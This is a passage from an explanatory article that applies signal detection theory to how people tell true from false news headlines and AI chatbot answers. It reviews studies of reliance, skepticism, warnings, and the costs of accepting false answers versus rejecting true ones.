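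Other evidence is mixed. Four research teams repeated a Bad News experiment with more true posts than the original, and found that the game reduced belief in true posts as much, or almost as much, as belief in false ones. An Indian study by Iyengar and colleagues found that skill improved considerably, but it had no comparison group and used different headlines before and after the game.

The fullest defence of the games also uses signal detection theory. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants in a single statistical model. They found that both games and short videos consistently improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news, without making them more skeptical or more credulous overall. Sander van der Linden, a co-author of the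 meta-analysis, also co-wrote several of the original studies of the games.

Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal of the earlier reanalysis. The two results conflict on response bias but are compatible on skill, because a modest improvement lies well within the earlier paper's margin of error and a much larger dataset could detect it. The wider range of interventions may explain part of the conflict, since a video about a single technique may not affect people the same way as 15 minutes spent inventing false news. The larger analysis makes a small gain in skill more believable, but it doesn't show that every game avoids making people more suspicious of all news.

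Some of the games' supporters have also worked on improving them. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, including van der Linden, report better discernment when a game comes with exercises that give players feedback. Such feedback could plausibly build real skill, because players who wrongly reject a true item can learn that it was true.

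The concern also applies to interventions other than games. Clayton and colleagues found in 2020 that a general warning about misleading information on social media lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024), Hoes and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about several common interventions. Altay and Pfänder have proposed reanalysing the wider research on such interventions with signal detection theory, arguing that simple discernment measures mix up sensitivity and response bias.

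### More than one threshold

Batailler and colleagues' finding that people apply different thresholds to headlines that fit their views and headlines that don't has since led to a research programme. In *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026) split judgments of truth into three parts: how well people tell true from false, how ready they are overall to call something false, and how much more readily they accept claims that fit their views. They call the third part myside bias.

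A single value of c hides myside bias, because someone who accepts every claim that suits her and rejects every claim that doesn't could have an overall c of 0 and appear unbiased. According to *Gullibility's Mirror Image*, the John Templeton Foundation's summary of this research, people are quite good at telling true information from false, and partisan bias more often makes them doubt truths than believe falsehoods. A study that showed people only false claims would therefore miss most of the errors caused by partisan bias.

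Survey researchers have also used the method. In *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill?*, Schemer, Tulin and Hameleers (2026) examined how the news people follow relates to their judgments of true and false claims about Russia's war against Ukraine. They analysed sensitivity separately from what they call absolute response bias, the strength of a person's tendency to accept or reject claims. By that measure, someone who believes nearly everything and someone who doubts nearly everything can be equally biased. The measure is useful for studying how far people judge without regard to the evidence, but testing whether an intervention spreads distrust also requires the direction of the bias.

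### From headlines to AI answers

The formulas for d′, c and the discernment score do not depend on the items being headlines, so the methods apply directly to AI answers. The findings about headlines may not apply, because people read a chatbot's answer in a different situation than they read headlines.

The largest effect in Batailler and colleagues' data was partisan, but most questions people ask a chatbot are not. Someone who asks about a drug dose or a train connection usually has no reason to prefer one answer. Myside bias may still appear when people ask about politics or check something they already believe. A researcher who mixes such questions with neutral ones should calculate a separate threshold for each kind.

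People also tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know, so they often lack the knowledge that sometimes lets a newspaper reader recognize a false headline. Batailler and colleagues cite a review by Brashier and Marsh that links knowledge to sensitivity (d′) and credulity to response bias. On that view, chatbot users should have a lower d′ than news readers, at least when they ask about unfamiliar subjects.

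The available figures fit this, though the comparison is rough. Participants in the studies above had average areas under the ROC curve of 0.70 to 0.89 before playing the games. The average was about 0.6 in the study of AI answers led by Mark Steyvers. The items differed in difficulty, so the gap can't be attributed to AI alone. Participants in such experiments also usually haven't asked the questions themselves, and may care less about the answers than someone who has.

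News comes from many sources, and readers use a source's reputation to judge whether a story is true. Batailler and colleagues expect reputation to affect mainly the threshold, so that people accept reports from outlets they trust and reject reports from outlets they distrust. A chatbot gives its true and false answers under the same name, so its reputation can't help people pick out the false ones. If an answer links to outside pages, their reputations may help, provided the user looks at the pages and they support what the chatbot wrote.

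Style is also a weaker guide to false AI answers than to false news. The inoculation games teach people to recognise the methods of deliberate deception, such as frightening language or fake experts. A hallucination isn't written to mislead, and the model words it in much the same way as a correct answer. Participants in the 2024 experiment by Nahar and colleagues caught far more gross fabrications than subtle ones, which suggests that they relied on how plausible the content was. A lesson on manipulative style would do little to help them spot a wrong date or dosage.

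The starting threshold may differ too. Participants in the headline experiments leaned towards rejecting, while those in Steyvers's study overestimated how accurate the AI answers were. If people do start out trusting a chatbot too much, a warning that only made them more suspicious would move their threshold closer to the middle and raise their discernment score, even if their d′ stayed the same. A similar warning would lower the scores of the headline readers, who were already suspicious. Researchers who report only a discernment score for AI answers are therefore especially likely to mistake increased suspicion for a better ability to tell true answers from false ones.

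## Believing an answer, relying on it and checking it

The hit rate and the false-alarm rate also depend on what a researcher counts as rejecting an answer. Yazan and colleagues asked participants which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The answer is the Champawat tigress, but the chatbot told some participants that it was the Anopheles mosquito. Suppose a participant doubted this and searched the web, but read that mosquitoes cause more deaths than any other animal and chose the mosquito. Her response would count as a hit if the researcher recorded her doubt, but as a miss if the researcher recorded her final choice.

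### Doubting, checking, finding the error and not following

In their June 2026 review, Blanchard and colleagues define skepticism as recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking, verification as comparing it with other sources, and reliance as letting it affect one's decision. They also distinguish attempted from successful verification, because a person can check an answer and still miss an error.

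| Response | How a researcher can record it | Why it may not amount to detection |
|---|---|---|
| Doubting the answer | Ratings of accuracy or confidence | The person may follow the answer anyway |
| Checking it | Logs of pages visited or follow-up questions | The check may not turn up the error |
| Finding the error | Asking the person to correct the answer or say what is wrong | The person may still leave the error in her work |
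| Not following it | Comparing the person's final choice with the answer | She may distrust every answer, or have ignored this one |

All 18 studies in the review's table examined reliance, six examined verification and only two examined skepticism. Researchers mostly infer doubt from what people do afterwards, which makes a failed warning hard to interpret. In one trial, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not detectably change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. The students may have ignored the notice, doubted the advice without checking it, or checked it and found nothing wrong. Each of these problems needs a different remedy. Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions they reviewed, but most of the studies can't show at which step the warnings failed.

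People who doubt AI in general may still be influenced by a particular false answer. The review describes an experiment in which discrediting AI as a source lowered people's trust in it but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims that AI had generated. People may also accept an answer they doubt. In the 77-participant study of planted misinformation mentioned in the first section, some of those who relied most on the model hesitated over false content and then accepted it.

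Checking can be just as unselective. Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension to log the pages their 199 participants opened. Of these, 82 looked something up on ordinary websites, as opposed to AI tools, for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Whether the chatbot's answer was right had no detectable effect on whether people looked elsewhere. If a researcher counted checking as rejection, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate would be about the same, so d′ would be close to 0. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult outside sources, so checking depended more on the person than on the answer. Visiting more ordinary websites did not predict more accurate choices. These habits may not be typical, since most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension.

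A person can also reject a false answer without knowing the true one. Each of the six questions in Yazan and colleagues' study had four options, so when the chatbot was wrong, a participant could reject its answer and still pick one of the two other wrong ones. The researchers therefore analysed agreement with the chatbot separately from accuracy. In a task with only two options, a participant who rejects a wrong answer always picks the right one, so the two measures give the same information.

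The accuracy of people's final decisions is an even less direct sign of what they believed. Blanchard and colleagues cite a medical experiment in which 1,298 members of the public used language models to work out what was wrong in ten invented cases. The models identified relevant conditions 94.9 percent of the time when researchers tested them alone, but people using them did so less than 34.5 percent of the time. The models may have given people different answers in conversation, so the gap doesn't show that people rejected correct answers.

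Researchers can't measure reliance just by asking people how much they rely on a system either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed the advice, so the ratings accounted for only about 18 percent of the variation in how often they followed it.

### Overreliance, underreliance and appropriate reliance

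Overreliance is accepting AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting advice that is right. If every answer counts as either accepted or rejected, the overreliance rate is 100 percent minus the hit rate, and the underreliance rate is the false-alarm rate. A study that reports only a fall in overreliance therefore has the same weakness as one that reports only a rise in rejected false answers. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment that also measured appropriate reliance, in which 400 participants worked on logic and estimation problems. A disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied its answer each reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the task, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance.

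Researchers use "appropriate reliance" in two ways. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) describe it as following a recommendation if and only if it is correct. This is a standard for decisions, and someone who accepts everything from a very reliable system will usually meet it. The other definition requires people to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference, which someone who accepts everything never does.

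Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found no agreement on how to define or measure it. They classed the interventions' effects as positive in seven studies, negative in five and absent or unclear in six. Because the definitions vary, some of the positive results may reflect greater skill at judging answers, while others may only show that people followed a good system more often.

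### Measures that start from the user's first answer

A person who gives the same answer as an AI system may have relied on it, or may have known the answer already. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, dealt with this by asking people to answer twice, before and after they saw the advice. Their two measures use only cases in which either the person's first answer or the advice was right, but not both. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the full definitions, which come to this:

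RAIR = (first answer wrong, advice right, final answer right) / (first answer wrong, advice right)

RSR = (first answer right, advice wrong, final answer right) / (first answer right, advice wrong)

Each bracket is a count of cases. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people correct their own mistake when the AI's advice is right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often they keep their own right answer when the advice is wrong.

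RSR resembles a hit rate, and 100 percent minus RAIR resembles a false-alarm rate. But a hit rate covers all wrong advice, while RSR leaves out wrong advice on questions the person had also got wrong. A false-alarm rate covers all right advice, while RAIR leaves out right advice that confirmed what the person already thought.

The difference can be large. Suppose a woman answers a series of two-option questions, gets 60 percent right on her own, and never changes an answer after seeing the AI system's advice. When the advice is wrong, she disagrees with it 60 percent of the time, because that is how often she is right. When the advice is right, she disagrees with it 40 percent of the time. Her hit rate of 60 percent and false-alarm rate of 40 percent give a d′ of 0.51, although she ignored the advice. Her RSR of 100 percent and RAIR of 0 show that she kept to her own answers.

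In a two-option task, someone who switched to the AI's answer at random would have a RAIR and an RSR that added up to 100 percent. A higher total suggests that the person can tell when to switch. If every task had two options, the pooled figures from Berger and colleagues in the first section are equivalent to an RSR of 80 percent and a RAIR of 34 percent. Those add up to 114 percent, so people did slightly better than random switching.

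Even that small advantage may not come from judging the advice. RAIR uses cases where the person's first answer was wrong, and RSR uses cases where it was right. If people feel less sure of their wrong answers, they will switch more often when they are wrong, even if they don't examine the advice. For the same reason, calculating d′ from the two measures would mean comparing questions the person found hard with questions she found easy.

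The two measures can also reveal a general shift towards following advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations based on the features behind a prediction, and lowered RSR compared with no explanation. People corrected more of their own errors but also gave up more of their own right answers, as they would if they had just become more willing to switch. Schemmer and colleagues got a more encouraging result, with explanations that affected RAIR but had no significant effect on RSR, according to *Explain To Decide* (2023). A rise in one measure with no fall in the other would mean that people had got better at knowing when to switch, but a non-significant effect doesn't rule out a fall.

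Both measures ignore cases in which the first answer and the advice agree. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), He, Kuiper and Gadiraju defend this restriction because agreement doesn't clearly show reliance. But agreement influences what people do next. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), Gor, Sung and colleagues report on trivia tournaments in which teams of experienced players gave an answer, saw suggestions from two AI teammates, and then gave a final answer. Teams missed 3.9 percent of their opportunities to benefit from a correct suggestion. This underreliance rose to 64.5 percent when one AI teammate agreed with the team's wrong first answer. In 5.5 percent of cases, teams reached the right answer although neither they nor the AI had it at first. RAIR and RSR leave out these successes.

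Requiring a first answer is a more basic limitation in studies of chatbots. Many people ask a chatbot because they have no answer of their own, so making them guess first changes the situation the study is meant to measure.

### The used-car experiment

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested whether people judge AI advice better when they can see more of how the system reached it. Their 240 participants had experience buying or evaluating used cars but were not professionals. Each saw 16 listings from a German website, with photographs, technical details and the asking price, and decided whether the price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had established the right answers.

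The advice came from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model. For each listing, the researchers asked the model for separate verdicts from the photographs, from the technical details and from both together. They used the third verdict as the advice. They chose listings so that the advice was right 75 percent of the time, both when the first two verdicts agreed and when they disagreed. Agreement between those two verdicts therefore gave participants no information about whether the advice was right.

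The researchers assigned 60 participants to each of four displays. We calculated d′ and c in the table below from the pooled rates, counting overriding wrong advice as a hit and overriding right advice as a false alarm. We also calculated the first two percentages in the middle rows from the shares of all decisions reported in the paper.

| Display | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Decisions that were right | d′ | c |
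|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| With the two separate verdicts | 72.1% | 36.4% | 63.1% | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| With an explanation | 71.9% | 40.0% | 63.9% | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| With separate verdicts and explanations | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% | 0.38 | 0.56 |

People followed more of the right advice and overrode less of the wrong advice with the richest display than with the plainest. Sensitivity hardly changed, but c rose by about 0.25, so participants became more inclined to accept whatever the system recommended, which is the opposite of blanket skepticism.

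The evidence for a change in c is also much stronger than the evidence for a change in d′. If every decision were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.12 to 0.39 for the change in c, and from about −0.19 to 0.34 for the change in d′. The true intervals are probably wider, because each person judged 16 listings and many people judged the same ones. The richest display could therefore have made people moderately better or slightly worse at spotting wrong advice.

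People still made more right decisions with the richest display, because the advice was usually right. Compared with the plainest display, they followed 9.6 percentage points more of the right advice and overrode 8.4 points less of the wrong advice. If e is the share of advice that is wrong, the change in accuracy is:

9.6 × (1 − e) − 8.4 × e

This is zero when e is about 0.53. If the system had been wrong more often than that and people had behaved the same way, the richest display would have lowered their accuracy. Someone who accepted every recommendation unread would have been right 75 percent of the time, more often than participants were even with the richest display.

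Mishra and colleagues define appropriate reliance as making the right final decision. Explanations significantly improved reliance by that definition, but the researchers point out that this doesn't mean people got better at telling right advice from wrong. With explanations, people followed significantly more of the right advice, while their overriding of wrong advice fell from 40.0 to 37.7 percent, which was not a significant change. A direct test found no significant difference between the effects of explanations on right and wrong advice, so the apparent selective benefit may not be real. Only a quarter of the advice was wrong, which made a change there harder to detect.

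Showing people the separate verdicts changed their behaviour when the verdicts agreed, but made almost no difference when they disagreed. Agreeing verdicts raised the share of right advice that people followed from 70.8 to 80.0 percent and cut the share of wrong advice they overrode from 37.5 to 25.0 percent. These rates imply that c rose from 0.43 to 0.76 while d′ went from 0.23 to 0.17. Participants seem to have taken agreement as confirmation, although both verdicts came from the same model and could share its mistakes.

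Mishra and colleagues didn't ask for a first judgment without advice, so nobody can calculate RAIR or RSR from their data or tell how much of the d′ of about 0.3 came from weighing the advice. Someone who ignored the system and judged 56 percent of the prices correctly would have had the same d′ as the group with the plainest display.

### When people could say "I don't know"

The used-car experiment forced participants to choose, but outside the laboratory people can also decline to choose. In signal detection terms, a person then has two thresholds for how false an answer seems. They reject answers above the upper threshold, accept answers below the lower one, and suspend judgment on those in between.

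A study's estimate of response bias depends on how the researcher counts these suspended judgments. Suppose a reader rejects 54 percent of false answers and 16 percent of true ones, and is undecided about another 25 percent of the false answers and 22 percent of the true ones. Her d′ is about 1.1 whether or not "I don't know" counts as rejection, but her c changes. If the researcher counts only clear rejections, her c is 0.45, a lean towards accepting. If "I don't know" counts as rejection too, her c is −0.25, a lean towards rejecting.

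*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details that people rarely write about online, so the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always gave a wrong answer. Participants typed their answers and could always decline to give one. Only some had access to the AI. In the first four experiments, those participants chose whether to ask for its advice, and in the fifth the advice appeared automatically.

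In three of the experiments, some participants also earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for declining. This table gives the share of questions on which people suspended judgment.

| Experiment | Without AI | With AI | Without AI, money at stake | With AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | | |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | | |
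| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (advice shown automatically) | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

When no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5 percent of the questions correctly and people with AI only 9.2 percent. The second experiment measured confidence, and people with AI were much more confident in their answers, at 75.9 out of 100 compared with 29.6 for people without it. Some people who followed the AI would otherwise have been right, so it must have done more than supply answers to people who had none.

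Putting money at stake made people ask for AI advice less often and, when they had access to AI, answer more questions correctly. But it did little to restore "I don't know" answers, even though the payment rule made declining the better choice for anyone less than 50 percent likely to be right. In the second experiment, people with AI and money at stake answered 17 percent of questions correctly and declined 2 percent. If those percentages cover all six questions, they lost an average of about 38 cents, compared with about 8 cents for people without AI.

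Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that people without AI suspended judgment less often in that experiment because being asked how sure they were encouraged them to guess. They dropped the question in the next experiment, and the rate of suspended judgment went back up. Measuring one response to an answer may therefore change another.

The researchers argue that because the advice was usually wrong, sensible delegation to a reliable tool can't explain why people stopped saying "I don't know". Relying on the advice did give people poor results, but their reasons for relying on it may still have been sensible. Someone who has found chatbots right about most things has good reason to expect a right answer about a turtle's colour too. If they give the chatbot's answer instead of none, they have misjudged how reliable it is on this kind of question, but they haven't necessarily lowered their standard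 for what counts as knowing.

Because the advice was almost always wrong, these experiments also can't show whether people would stop answering "I don't know" just as readily when the advice was right and doing so would help them. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the effect is as large with a system that is usually correct.

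## How much skepticism is right

How readily a user should reject an AI system's answers depends on how often the system is wrong and how much harm comes from accepting a false answer or rejecting a true one. People in the film experiments would have done better to ignore the AI system, which was almost always wrong. If they were equally suspicious of a chatbot that is almost always right, they would mostly be rejecting good answers.

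### The same warning at two error rates

The reader in the section on sensitivity and response bias rejected 60 percent of false answers and 20 percent of true ones. A warning moved her to 71 and 29 percent without changing her d′ of 1.10. Whether this makes her more accurate depends on p, the share of answers that are false:

accuracy = p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − F)

If two thirds of the answers are false, as in the experiments by Nahar and colleagues, the warning raises the reader's accuracy from about 67 to 71 percent. If only 5 percent are false, it lowers her accuracy from 79 to 71 percent. It makes no difference if about 46 percent are false.

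Reading the answers does not always improve accuracy either. When two thirds are false, someone who rejects them all unread is right 67 percent of the time, as often as the reader was before her warning. When 5 percent are false, someone who accepts them all unread is right 95 percent of the time, far more often than she is. But accuracy weights all mistakes equally, and a person who accepts everything also accepts the dangerous errors.

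Real error rates differ widely, even on one subject. Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) compares tests of chatbots on the November 2026 US elections. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, found at least one factual error in nearly 40 percent of answers. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, used real voters' questions and found a clear factual error in 5.1 percent of answers, though 13.9 percent of those about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. The news agency that reported Forum AI's figure did not explain how the company scored the answers. An answer with one factual error may still be mostly true, so neither group's error rate is exactly a base rate of false answers.

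Most AI answers may be wrong on some subjects. Tom's Guide's *AI could be costing you money* reports a test by Saturn, an AI and technology firm, in which chatbots failed 57 percent of financial questions and 88 percent of complex ones. Saturn counted incomplete answers as failures along with wrong ones, but a user who has found a chatbot reliable on other subjects still can't assume it is as reliable on financial questions such as tax.

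### The predictive value of a rejection

The predictive value of a rejection is the share of rejected answers that are in fact false:

predictive value = p × H / [p × H + (1 − p) × F]

Suppose the reader sees 1,000 answers, of which 50 are false.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| False answers rejected (of 50) | 30 | 35 |
| True answers rejected (of 950) | 190 | 277 |
| Predictive value of a rejection | 14% | 11% |
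| Share of accepted answers that are false | 2.6% | 2.1% |

Even before the warning, about six in every seven answers she rejects are true. The warning leads her to reject about 5 more false answers and 87 more true ones. The answers she accepts become slightly more reliable, but they were already much more reliable than the full set she was given.

If two thirds of the answers were false, the predictive value would be 86 percent before the warning and 83 percent after it. An experiment with mostly false answers is therefore a poor guide to how often a participant's rejections would be correct in daily use, even if her hit rate and false-alarm rate stayed the same.

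### The best threshold

A low predictive value does not prove that someone rejects too much, because missing a false answer may be far worse than losing a true one. She should reject an answer when accepting it would do more harm on average:

chance that it is false × cost of accepting a false answer > chance that it is true × cost of rejecting a true answer

Each cost is how much worse off she is than if she had made the right choice. The two chances depend on the base rate and on how false the answer seems. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer is false are p / (1 − p) multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely a false answer is as a true one to give exactly this impression. Rearranging gives the best threshold:

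reject when likelihood ratio > [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of rejecting a true answer / cost of accepting a false one]

Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, derives the same rule for any task in which an observer decides whether a signal is present.

If 5 percent of answers are false and both mistakes are equally bad, the right-hand side is 19. The reader should then reject an answer only if her impression of it is at least 19 times as likely to come from a false answer as from a true one. With a d′ of 1.10 she almost never has so strong an impression, so she should accept almost everything. If accepting a false answer is instead 19 times as bad as rejecting a true one, the right-hand side is 1 and the best threshold is midway between the two curves, where hers was after the warning.

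The following table gives her best threshold in these and other cases.

| Share of answers that are false | Cost of accepting a false answer (rejecting a true one = 1) | Likelihood ratio needed | False answers rejected | True answers rejected | Predictive value of a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 19 | 2% | under 0.1% | 58% |
| 5% | 19 | 1 | 71% | 29% | 11% |
| 5% | 100 | 0.19 | 98% | 83% | 6% |
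| 40% | 1 | 1.5 | 57% | 18% | 68% |
| 67% | 1 | 0.5 | 88% | 53% | 77% |

The warning can help her even if it doesn't move her to the best threshold. When 5 percent of answers are false, going from rejecting 60 percent of false answers and 20 percent of true ones to rejecting 71 percent and 29 percent means she rejects about 16 more true answers for each extra false one she catches. The change helps her if accepting a false answer does more than about 16 times as much harm as rejecting a true one.

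When accepting a false answer is 100 times as harmful as rejecting a true one, 94 percent of the answers she rejects are true, and she is still right to reject them. Nesse (2018) uses this reasoning in *The smoke detector principle* to explain why the body often reacts to dangers that aren't there. Vomiting or a burst of anxiety does little harm compared with failing to respond to a real threat, so even a well-regulated defence produces many false alarms. Nesse adds that better information allows fewer false alarms without any loss of safety. Ana, the invented user with a d′ of 2.12, could catch the same 98 percent of false answers while rejecting about 48 percent of true ones instead of 83.

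When people only accept or reject each answer, the discernment score is highest when their threshold is at a likelihood ratio of 1. Under the formula, a researcher who treats the highest score as the best behaviour is therefore assuming how bad it is to accept a false answer compared with rejecting a true one. If half the answers are false, the researcher is assuming that the two mistakes are equally bad. If 5 percent are false, the assumption is that accepting a false answer is 19 times as bad.

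### Which mistake is worse

Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, argue that accepting incorrect advice is a worse mistake than rejecting correct advice. They studied 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India, who visit families to advise on matters such as pregnancy and vaccination. Each worker read four mocked-up chatbot conversations, half of them with incorrect advice, and said whether she would follow the advice.

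A health worker who rejects correct advice from the chatbot can still rely on her training, supervisors and peers, so the researchers consider the chatbot at worst unhelpful in that case. If she follows incorrect advice, she may give the wrong dose or give a family bad guidance. One participant was unsure about the chatbot's incorrect advice that a child who misses the measles-rubella vaccine at nine months should not have it later, but she agreed because the chatbot attributed the advice to another health worker.

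The strength of this argument depends on the usual standard of care. Wadhwa and colleagues themselves describe workers with limited training and slow access to experts, and they warn that delayed guidance can lead to a missed referral for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. One participant said that her supervisor was often a few kilometres away and that she rarely had a phone signal at the childcare centre where she worked. In *ASHABot* (2024), a field study of a real chatbot for such workers, they used the chatbot's accurate answers to support decisions about care and to persuade the people they cared for, so a worker who rejected those answers would lose that help.

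Doctors can also keep their own wrong answer when a model gives them the right one. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), doctors who had answered a case wrongly without help adopted a language model's correct answer 64.3 percent of the time, but not in the other 35.7 percent. The opposite mistake was about as common. When the model was wrong, doctors who had been right kept their answer 64.6 percent of the time and gave it up in the other 35.4 percent.

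People who can't tell when an AI system is right benefit from trusting it more only if it is more accurate than they are. A model of advice-taking by Berger and colleagues shows why. It assumes that a person's mistakes and the system's are independent. Suppose a person alone gets 60 of 100 two-option questions right and the system gets 80 right. They disagree on 44, and the system is right on 32 of those, so rejecting all its advice loses 32 right answers and avoids 12 wrong ones. If the system got only 50 right, they would disagree on 50 questions and the person would be right on 30 of them, so rejecting all the advice would be better.

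Whether the health workers were too trusting depends on the error rate of the advice. In scenarios with clear answers, they rejected 41 percent of incorrect advice and 15 percent of correct advice, which implies a d′ of about 0.80 and a c of about 0.62, a clear lean towards accepting. Half the advice was wrong, so they accepted too much if following wrong advice is even slightly worse than rejecting correct advice. With a chatbot that was wrong 5 percent of the time, the same threshold would be best if following wrong advice were about 12 times as harmful as rejecting correct advice. That ratio is plausible for a drug dose but probably too high for many everyday questions.

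Others worry more about people rejecting true information, because there is much more of it. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, modelled people whose news was 5 percent misinformation, and who accepted 60 percent of the reliable items and 30 percent of the unreliable ones. The model's score was the share of all news that was reliable and accepted, minus the share that was misinformation and accepted.

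Ending belief in misinformation altogether would raise this score by 1.5 points. Acerbi and colleagues report that accepting one percentage point more of the reliable news would raise it by the same amount. Based on their starting figures, the increase needed is closer to 1.6 points, but that is still tiny compared with eliminating all belief in misinformation. If people accepted 90 percent of misinformation at the start, accepting less than 5 points more of the reliable news would still match the effect of ending that belief.

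The model gives every item the same importance, but one piece of false medical advice could outweigh many true items. Acerbi and colleagues reply that a true item could counter any false one, and that believing the true item is as beneficial as believing the false one is harmful. They also cite evidence that most misinformation has little effect on people, even when it appears very damaging.

Their first reply works only if a person who rejects the truth then acts as if the opposite were true. A health worker who disbelieved correct advice to give a late vaccine, and did nothing more, would leave the child as unprotected as one who believed false advice. But if she asked a nurse, the child would get the vaccine after a delay. The evidence of small effects comes from news, where people often read about things they will never act on. Someone who asks a chatbot for a dose or a deadline usually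 means to use the answer.

The chatbot experiment by Yazan and colleagues is a small test of both positions. Participants who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, and trust had no detectable effect on accuracy across all questions. If the chatbot had been wrong much less often, the more trusting participants would probably have been more accurate overall. They would still have been the most likely to be misled by its rare errors, so whether they were better off would depend on how serious those errors were.

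### When rejecting means checking

A user who doubts an answer can also look it up, and then a false alarm wastes only the time the check takes. Landy gives the example of an airport baggage screener. It makes sense to search many harmless bags, because a needless search only delays and annoys a passenger, whereas a missed bomb could destroy a plane. This is true even though weapons are so rare that the base rate alone would justify letting nearly every bag through.

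In one of the election errors that Infobae describes, wrongly trusting the AI would also do more harm than wrongly doubting it. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash gave November 3 as the last day to request a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, when the real deadline was a week earlier. A voter who relied on that date would have requested the ballot too late to use it, while one who doubted a correct date would have spent a few minutes checking the state's election website.

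Suppose that checking takes k minutes and reveals an error with probability r, and that accepting a false answer causes trouble worth L minutes. If a check never leads the user to reject a true answer, checking everything is better than checking nothing when:

p × r × L > k

If 5 percent of answers are false and a two-minute check catches every error, checking every answer saves time on average when an undetected false answer would waste more than 40 minutes. If the check catches only half the errors, the threshold rises to 80 minutes. Users benefit even if they can't spot false answers without checking, though those who can could save more time by checking only the suspicious ones.

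Checking sometimes reveals very little, as when people visited ordinary websites in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, though consulting other AI sources did predict more accurate choices. A web search was probably less useful there than it normally is, because the researchers chose questions on which sources conflict, and the chatbot's wrong answers were the most common misleading ones in the search results. Checking can also do harm. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which searching online made people 18 to 22 percent more likely to rate false or misleading news articles as true.

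The effort of checking also adds up. Yazan and colleagues cite an estimate that 88 percent of the statements in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking. A person who checked them all would lose most of the convenience of asking a chatbot, so it makes sense to check only the answers that could do real damage if wrong. People can pick those out based on the question, without judging whether a particular answer is true.

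### Skepticism without discernment

People who can't tell true answers from false ones should treat nearly all answers alike. If the bell curves have equal width, the best value of c is the natural logarithm of the required likelihood ratio, divided by d′. As d′ gets smaller, the best threshold moves further from the midpoint.

Participants in the study of AI answers led by Mark Steyvers had a d′ of roughly 0.35. If the required likelihood ratio is 2, someone with that d′ should reject only about 4 percent of false answers and 2 percent of true ones. If the ratio is 0.5, she should reject about 98 percent of false answers and 96 percent of true ones. Her impressions of individual answers contain so little information that she is in effect deciding whether to use the chatbot for that kind of question at all.

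Ben, the invented user who rejected 80 percent of true and false answers alike, has a d′ of 0, so he can do no better than accepting every answer or rejecting every answer. A fifth of his chatbot's answers are false. He should therefore reject them all if accepting a false answer does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a true one, and accept them all if it does less than four times as much. Rejecting 80 percent at random is worse than the better of those two choices, unless the ratio is exactly four to one, when all three are equally good.

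Blanket skepticism can therefore be the right policy. If Tom's Guide's figures are representative, chatbots usually get complex tax questions wrong, so a person who knows this is sensible to ignore their answers, even if she couldn't find the error in any of them.

A warning that only makes people more skeptical can help them for the same reason. But to show that it does, a researcher has to state the error rate and the harm from each kind of mistake for which the benefit holds. A warning that helps people with tax questions may harm them on subjects the chatbot usually gets right, unless they adjust their thresholds to the subject. Laboratory studies suggest that people do adjust, but by less than the error rates and harms warrant. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) calls this tendency "sluggish beta".

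## How detection changes when errors are rare or common

A person's hit rate and false-alarm rate can change with the share of answers that are false. People may stop looking for errors when errors are rare, and may begin to doubt every answer when errors are common. For two decades, psychologists have studied how rarity affects detection in visual search tasks, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag.

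### Rare targets

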